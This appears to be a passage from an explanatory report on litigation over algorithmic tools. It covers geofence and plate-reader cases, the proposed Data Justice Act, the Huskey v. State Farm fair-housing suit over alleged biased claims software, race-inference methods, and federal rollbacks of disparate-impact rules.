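State law in New York kept most police disciplinary records from the defence, so the Legal Aid Society had already built CAPstat, a public database of lawsuits and complaints against officers, without waiting for such reforms. It helps lawyers question an officer's credibility, though keeping it accurate takes constant work.

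### From disclosure to limits on data

Southerland's writing goes further than these recommendations, which assume that police will keep using the tools. His article *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, listed by the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, is about using community control and oversight laws to "resist and abolish" police surveillance technology. These laws typically require police to get approval from elected officials before acquiring a surveillance tool. The tool can then be debated at a public meeting before anyone is arrested, rather than at a single defendant's trial.

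The Center's Technology & Racial Justice Collaborative supports that kind of campaigning. The Center built the network's bill tracker after advocates asked for one, and in February 2025 it added an online portal where members share research and organise.

The Center's most ambitious proposal is a model law for cities, counties and states, set out in *The Data Justice Act* (Resheff, Witt and colleagues, 2026). Southerland is one of the six authors. The Act treats personal data as the property of the person it describes. Police would need an oversight body's approval before they used a surveillance tool, as well as independent testing by someone with no financial interest in its adoption. No one could face a legal consequence based on automated processing.

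The authors want to limit data collection itself because police data shape police decisions, which in turn shape the data police collect. If two neighbourhoods have identical crime rates but officers happen to record 11 offences in one and 10 in the other, a program that sends patrols where more crime is recorded will choose the first. The patrols then find more offences there because that is where they are looking, and the gap in recorded crime grows. Resheff and colleagues cite research in which tiny initial differences led a program to send nearly all patrols to one of two areas with the same amount of crime.

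In criminal cases, the state would have to tell the defence, without being asked, who had collected the accused's data, when, and how they had used it. The duty would extend to companies that sell tools to the police, such as Palantir. If the state failed to disclose evidence, the judge would have to bar it from trial.

The draft's discovery section covers information related to "an accused's personal data", which does not obviously include the evidence Lynch most needed, the photos of four other men. The commentary describes a broader duty that includes all exculpatory information, so a legislature could close this gap by copying the commentary into the statute.

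Another provision would require the state to destroy all the personal data it holds about a case after an acquittal or a final dismissal. That protects people from permanent police files, but it could also erase records that someone needs to sue over a wrongful arrest, unless they ask for a copy first. The authors accept that surveillance sometimes clears innocent people, but argue that these occasional cases do not justify collecting data on everyone.

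### Phone locations and number plates

In 2026 the Center and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, raised their concerns about police data in amicus briefs to the Supreme Court and a federal appeals court. Such briefs let outsiders advise a court on a case.

Chatrie v. United States began with a robbery in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. A detective who had run out of leads obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. The warrant covered a 150-metre radius. To comply, Google had to search the location histories of hundreds of millions of users.

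*Brief for the Innocence Project* (Fabricant, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) supported Okello Chatrie, the man identified through the warrant, and concentrated on the danger to innocent people. Google estimates each phone's position and draws a circle around it that is meant to contain the phone about 68% of the time, so roughly one phone in three may be outside its circle. In Chatrie's case the circles had radii of up to 387 metres, more than twice the radius of the search area. One person whose phone appeared in the results might instead have been in a nearby home, hotel or church.

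The brief also describes the case of Jorge Molina, whom Arizona police arrested for murder in 2018 because a phone logged into his Google account had been near the shooting. His stepfather had been using the phone. Text messages and Uber receipts supported Molina's alibi, but he spent six days in jail and lost his job and his car. Fabricant and colleagues blame tunnel vision and confirmation bias, because police who have fixed on a suspect tend to overlook other leads and give too much weight to anything that suggests guilt. The lawyers also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. In one study they cite, reviewers of mammograms found 68% of cancers unaided but only 52% when a computer aid failed.

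These examples show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. The lawyers say nobody knows how many people have been wrongly arrested, partly because courts often seal the warrants. Chatrie's case is an awkward example for them because the warrant led police to the robber.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Chatrie, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways, even if they have turned on Google's location history. Police therefore carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, when they obtain those records from a company. The Center had asked the justices to find this warrant unconstitutional, but they left that question to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS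 holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Google had announced in 2023 that it would move location histories onto users' devices, so the decision may matter most for records held by other companies.

In Schmidt v. City of Norfolk, two residents sued over the city's use of cameras that read license plates. Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 of these cameras, supplied by Flock, and police can search the results without a warrant. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture the whole of a person's movements, as the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) explains. The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit.

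*Brief of Amici Curiae the Innocence Project* (2026), the Center's brief in the appeal, by Wasserman and Center lawyer Nina Loshkajian, collects cases in which a plate reader's mistake put someone in danger. In San Francisco, a camera read a 3 as a 7, and officers held Denise Green at gunpoint without checking her plate. Police in Colorado handcuffed Brittany Gilliam and her family over an alert for a stolen motorcycle from Montana, although she was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. Flock claims its plate readers' accuracy is in the high nineties, but one of its representatives told an Iowa city council it was about 90%.

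The lawyers are less convincing when they cite a study of Piedmont, California, where 99.7% of plate-reader hits produced no investigative lead. Such a hit is not necessarily a misread, and most of the drivers may never have known about it.

The brief's evidence on race comes from camera locations that a magistrate judge unsealed during discovery in the lawsuit. Researchers compared the locations with census data and found at least one camera in 72% of Norfolk's majority-Black census tracts and in about 52% of its majority-white ones. Those percentages do not adjust for traffic or reported crime, which the city could cite to explain where it put the cameras. Wasserman and Loshkajian answer that reported crime partly reflects where police already patrol.

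The appeal, however, depends on whether using the cameras counts as a search, and Chatrie may help the residents on that point. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), that case concerned only a few hours of location data, far less than all of a person's movements. The city can reply that a number plate, unlike a phone's private location history, is visible to anyone on the pavement.

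## The Center's own lawsuit: Huskey v. State Farm

State Farm is a private insurer, so the homeowners suing it cannot use the constitutional right to due process that won the benefits cases. The Center and its co-counsel brought the homeowners' claim under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 federal law against housing discrimination. The homeowners blame the company's use of software they had never seen. They must prove that this particular practice caused a racial gap, but not that anyone at the company meant to treat Black customers worse.

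In June 2021, Jacqueline Huskey filed a claim for hail damage to her house in Matteson, Illinois. By her account, she heard nothing for more than a month, and then the adjuster who came would not inspect the outside of the roof. Almost four months after she filed, State Farm agreed to pay only for repairs inside. Meanwhile, leaks had damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms.

Riian Wynn joined the suit in March 2023. A year earlier, a storm had blown the roof membrane off her townhouse in Evanston and the three beside it. Wynn and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day. Wynn alleges that the company asked her for more documents and inspections than her neighbour, took about three months longer on her claim and covered less of the cost. The suit seeks money and a court order making State Farm monitor or audit its tools, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias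 Lawsuit*, a page by Sanford Heisler, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

### What 799 policyholders reported

The case began with a 2020 New York Times story about Black homeowners who struggled to get insurers to pay. Archer discussed it with a student fellow at the Center and with lawyers at Fairmark Partners, a Washington firm where one of her former students worked. They hired the polling company YouGov to survey State Farm's customers, and Archer was the lead researcher, NYU Law reported.

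In 2021 YouGov surveyed 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states. It asked how long their claims had taken, whether the company had wanted more paperwork, how often they had dealt with a claims handler and how the claim had ended. The lawyers set out three differences in the *Class Action Complaint* (2022):

| Experience | White respondents | Black respondents | Probability of such a gap by chance |
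|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
| Asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more dealings with staff | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

The paperwork gap is the most convincing result. The third result is weaker than the lawyers suggest, because researchers usually want a probability below 5% to call a difference statistically significant. The answer categories the lawyers compare also seem to overlap, since someone with exactly three interactions could fit both "one-to-three" and "three or more".

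A gap between two groups can have a cause other than discrimination. If burst pipes take longer to settle than hail damage, and more of the Black respondents had burst pipes, Black respondents would have waited longer even under a fair system. Researchers can check for this by comparing customers with similar damage, losses and policies, but the complaint does not state whether they did. Wynn's story provides some evidence because the same storm hit both homes, but it is only one comparison.

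The survey also cannot show that software was responsible, because a customer who is asked for more receipts has the same experience whether a program flagged them or an adjuster was suspicious.

The lawyers used securities filings, marketing material and State Farm's own website to connect the gap to an algorithm. In 2019, State Farm was the largest customer of Duck Creek, which makes insurance software. Duck Creek works with FRISS, a company that gives each claim a fraud score. Claims that score 50 or less can go straight to payment, and those with high scores go to an investigator. FRISS has advertised that it can use outside data, including "demographic data about the neighborhood".

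Such data could easily act as a proxy for race, but they would not explain what happened to Wynn. She and her neighbour lived in the same row of houses, so neighbourhood data should have affected both scores equally. The lawyers also suspect the use of voice recordings, browsing history and social media, which could differ between neighbours. They alleged most of this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but cannot yet prove.

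They also described a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, since an insurer finds fraud only in the claims it investigates.

State Farm told the New York Times that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold" and that it promptly pays what it owes. In court it criticised the survey's answer categories and the possible lack of controls for factors other than race. It also said it would show a legitimate business reason for its practices if the case got that far. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed to a 2022 patent in which State Farm acknowledged that biased training data can produce biased models and proposed a way to correct for it. The patent is about setting premiums, so it shows that the company understood the problem but not that its claims software had it.

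### One claim survives

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law could give them a remedy. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the three housing claims and let the third proceed.

Section 3604(a) of the Act forbids making a home "unavailable" because of race. Under the regional appeals court's precedents, that usually means making a home so unfit that the owner has to leave. Huskey had stayed in her damaged house. Wynn said she had lost the use of her home, but she did not say when, or whether the storm or the insurer's delay had made it unlivable. Their lawyers conceded that precedent was against them and preserved the argument for appeal.

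Section 3605 covers businesses that provide loans or "other financial assistance" for buying or repairing a home. The plaintiffs argued that an insurance payout is such assistance. In NAACP v. American Family (1992), however, the appeals court had held that insurers do not provide financial assistance, just as a supermarket selling bread at full price does not provide "food assistance". Federal judges in Connecticut and Washington, DC, have disagreed, but Kendall had to follow her own circuit's precedent.

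The surviving claim is under section 3604(b), which bans discrimination in services connected with the sale or rental of a home. The appeals court had accepted in its American Family decision that insurance could count as such a service, because mortgage lenders require it. State Farm objected that the court had never applied the section to the handling of claims. Kendall agreed, and wrote that the plaintiffs were "testing the FHA's boundaries", but she found no precedent that barred their claim. She reasoned that homeowners use most housing services after they move in, and that insurance does not stop being a service at that point.

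Kendall then considered disparate impact. In Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that plaintiffs must connect a statistical gap to a specific policy. Kendall accepted the survey as plausible evidence of a gap and the decision to automate claims processing as the policy. To connect the two, she relied on the plaintiffs' account of how anti-fraud algorithms tend to become biased.

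That last step is the weakest part of the case because the plaintiffs infer it from how this kind of software often behaves, not from anything known about State Farm's. The inference was enough to let them look for evidence, but they will need much more to win.

Kendall left open one defence, based on the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal statutes from overriding or interfering with state insurance regulation. In 1999 the appeals court relied on the Act to reject customers' challenge to limits on AIDS coverage, because judges would have had to decide whether the limits were actuarially sound, meaning justified by the insurer's expected costs. Kendall saw no such problem in asking whether State Farm had treated similar claims differently. Illinois also bans racial discrimination by insurers, so the federal claim seemed to support state law.

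The difficulty could return when the court considers damages. The plaintiffs argue that Black customers pay the same price for a worse product, and valuing that difference might require the court to examine how State Farm prices its policies. Their other theory, based on the cost and distress of waiting, avoids this problem. The plaintiffs also have support from Rebecca Pallmeyer (2024), another judge on the same court, who cited Kendall's ruling when she wrote that processing claims does not involve actuarial decisions.

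Huskey had left State Farm by then, so Kendall ruled that she could not seek an order changing how it handles future claims, though Wynn still could.

### The search for the algorithm

Unlike the Idaho plaintiffs, who knew that a formula had set their budgets, the plaintiffs in Huskey first had to find out whether an algorithm was involved.

The two sides agreed to exchange evidence in phases but disagreed about what the first phase should cover. State Farm wanted to limit it to machine learning and artificial intelligence. Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani rejected that in February 2024 because a simpler program could also sort claims. He also found the plaintiffs' request too broad, and limited the first phase to algorithmic tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones.

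He added that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The company's uncertainty is plausible because a large insurer may run dozens of programs, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a rule that sends every claim above $20,000 to a senior adjuster is one of the tools in dispute.

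Harjani told the parties to identify the tools before going through internal messages about them. He put off the statistics on all customers' claims until the second phase. That order makes sense if the aim is to keep costs down, but the plaintiffs could not use State Farm's records to check their survey until they had identified the software.

The plaintiffs also subpoenaed seven other companies, including Duck Creek, Salesforce and the data firm Verisk. In April 2024 a new magistrate judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, put the subpoenas on hold while he considered State Farm's request for a protective order, which shields a party from demands for evidence. He granted the request in January 2025 and denied most of the plaintiffs' motion to compel State Farm to hand over more evidence.

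The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) shows that the plaintiffs' defeat was only partial. Gilbert gave State Farm guidance on adding to its earlier answers and decided which subjects its representatives would have to testify about. He granted the protective order "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs can raise the matter again. In February 2026, more than three years after the case began, the parties were still exchanging evidence. No judge had decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether State Farm had discriminated.

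Other plaintiffs have had more success. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in Minnesota gave an insurer 21 days to produce documents in a suit over its alleged use of AI to deny care to elderly patients, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). Those plaintiffs were challenging a particular model, which they said had a 90% error rate, and demanding documents about a known model is much easier than asking a company to search for one.

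State Farm also faces a second suit of this kind. Romero (2025), in *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*, reported that an elderly, disabled Black couple in Montgomery, Alabama, had accused the company of using discriminatory algorithms to delay their claims.

### Measuring race when nobody has recorded it

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms would make discrimination easier to prove. A human adjuster may not know why one customer seemed suspicious, and nobody can repeat the adjuster's decision with the customer's race changed. An investigator can run a program again with different inputs, inspect its training data and count its results by race.

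Counting by race requires knowing each customer's race, and companies often have no complete record of it. Analysts can estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a customer with that name lives in an area that contains one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents but only one in 4,000 of its white residents. The calculation is:

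probability that the customer is Black = (0.4 × 0.001) ÷ (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.00025) ≈ 73%

In a study of waiting times, the analyst can count this customer's wait 73% towards the Black average and 27% towards the white one, rather than labeling the customer Black. Across thousands of claims, many of the individual errors cancel out.

In *Imperfect Inferences* (2022), Aaron Rieke, Southerland and two colleagues tested how well such methods work, using data from Uber customers who had reported their own race. Every method they tried put many people in the wrong group, but the methods reliably detected the direction of known racial disparities in the data. The researchers advised choosing a method to suit the problem, such as one based on addresses for a disparity linked to geography.

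That is good enough for an insurer deciding whether to investigate its own software, but it is a weaker basis for damages, which depend on the size of a disparity as well as its direction.

The plaintiffs say that State Farm could run such a test cheaply, and they are probably right, since it holds the claims data and can find out what software it uses. Kleinberg and his co-authors were optimistic only if rules gave investigators access to the data and the algorithm. That condition matters in Huskey because the supposed advantage of algorithms has so far been available to State Farm, while Archer and her colleagues have had to rely on a poll.

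### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. According to the order, the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026).

That September, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced that it would prioritize cases of intentional discrimination. On 9 December, the Justice Department published a final rule removing disparate-impact provisions from its own civil-rights regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

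In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to repeal its housing regulations on discriminatory effects, which date from 2013. Under these regulations, the plaintiff first shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect, and the defendant must then justify the practice. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. HUD said it proposed the repeal because courts, not agencies, should settle such questions.

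The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department announced one in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

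An insurer that feared a lawsuit could flag fewer Black customers until the percentages matched, which would mean deliberately treating people differently by race. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern about quotas in Inclusive Communities, and required proof of causation partly for that reason. But a company can often reduce a disparity without looking at any customer's race. If neighbourhood data add little to a fraud score's accuracy, the insurer can drop them for everyone.

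The Center, which has defended disparate-impact law in print, can sue without federal enforcement. The right to sue comes from the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it, so disparate-impact claims remain available without HUD's rule, as the law firm Nixon Peabody explained in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general, including Illinois's, made the same point in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, writing that a president or an agency cannot rewrite a law that Congress passed.

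Courts could still narrow the law themselves. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional. It argued that liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer should need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The opinion does not bind judges and is not about housing, but if they adopted its reasoning in housing cases, State Farm could probably defend almost any fraud filter that caught some fraud.

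Private enforcement also costs money. Non-profit groups handle most housing-discrimination complaints in the United States, and many rely on federal grants. The administration's attempts to cut their funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). These groups and the Justice Department together processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance does not see the drop as a sign of less discrimination.

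### A thumbprint at Six Flags

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which came up at the 2019 workshop, offers plaintiffs a much easier route. It requires a private company collecting a fingerprint or face scan to explain in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, and to get written consent. In 2014 the Six Flags amusement park near Chicago scanned the thumb of 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach for a season pass. His mother, Stacy, sued, saying nobody had given her the required information or asked for her consent.

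Six Flags argued that she could not sue because her son had suffered no actual injury, such as identity theft. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in Rosenbach v. Six Flags. It held that the company's failure to follow the law was enough for her to sue, because people lose the right to control their biometric data as soon as a company takes it without permission.

Huskey and Wynn have to show a racial disparity, identify the software and prove that it caused the disparity, mostly with evidence that State Farm holds. Rosenbach, by contrast, did not have to compare her son with other visitors or understand how the scanner worked.

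The easier route has its own faults. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Damages for repeated scans could ruin a company that scanned its workers' fingers every day without harming any of them, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company. The law also does not prohibit discrimination, so a business that gets a signature can still use the data unfairly.

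If insurers had a similar duty to tell customers when software has scored their claims, Huskey and Wynn would have known from the start whether there was an algorithm to challenge, though the disclosure would not have proved bias either.
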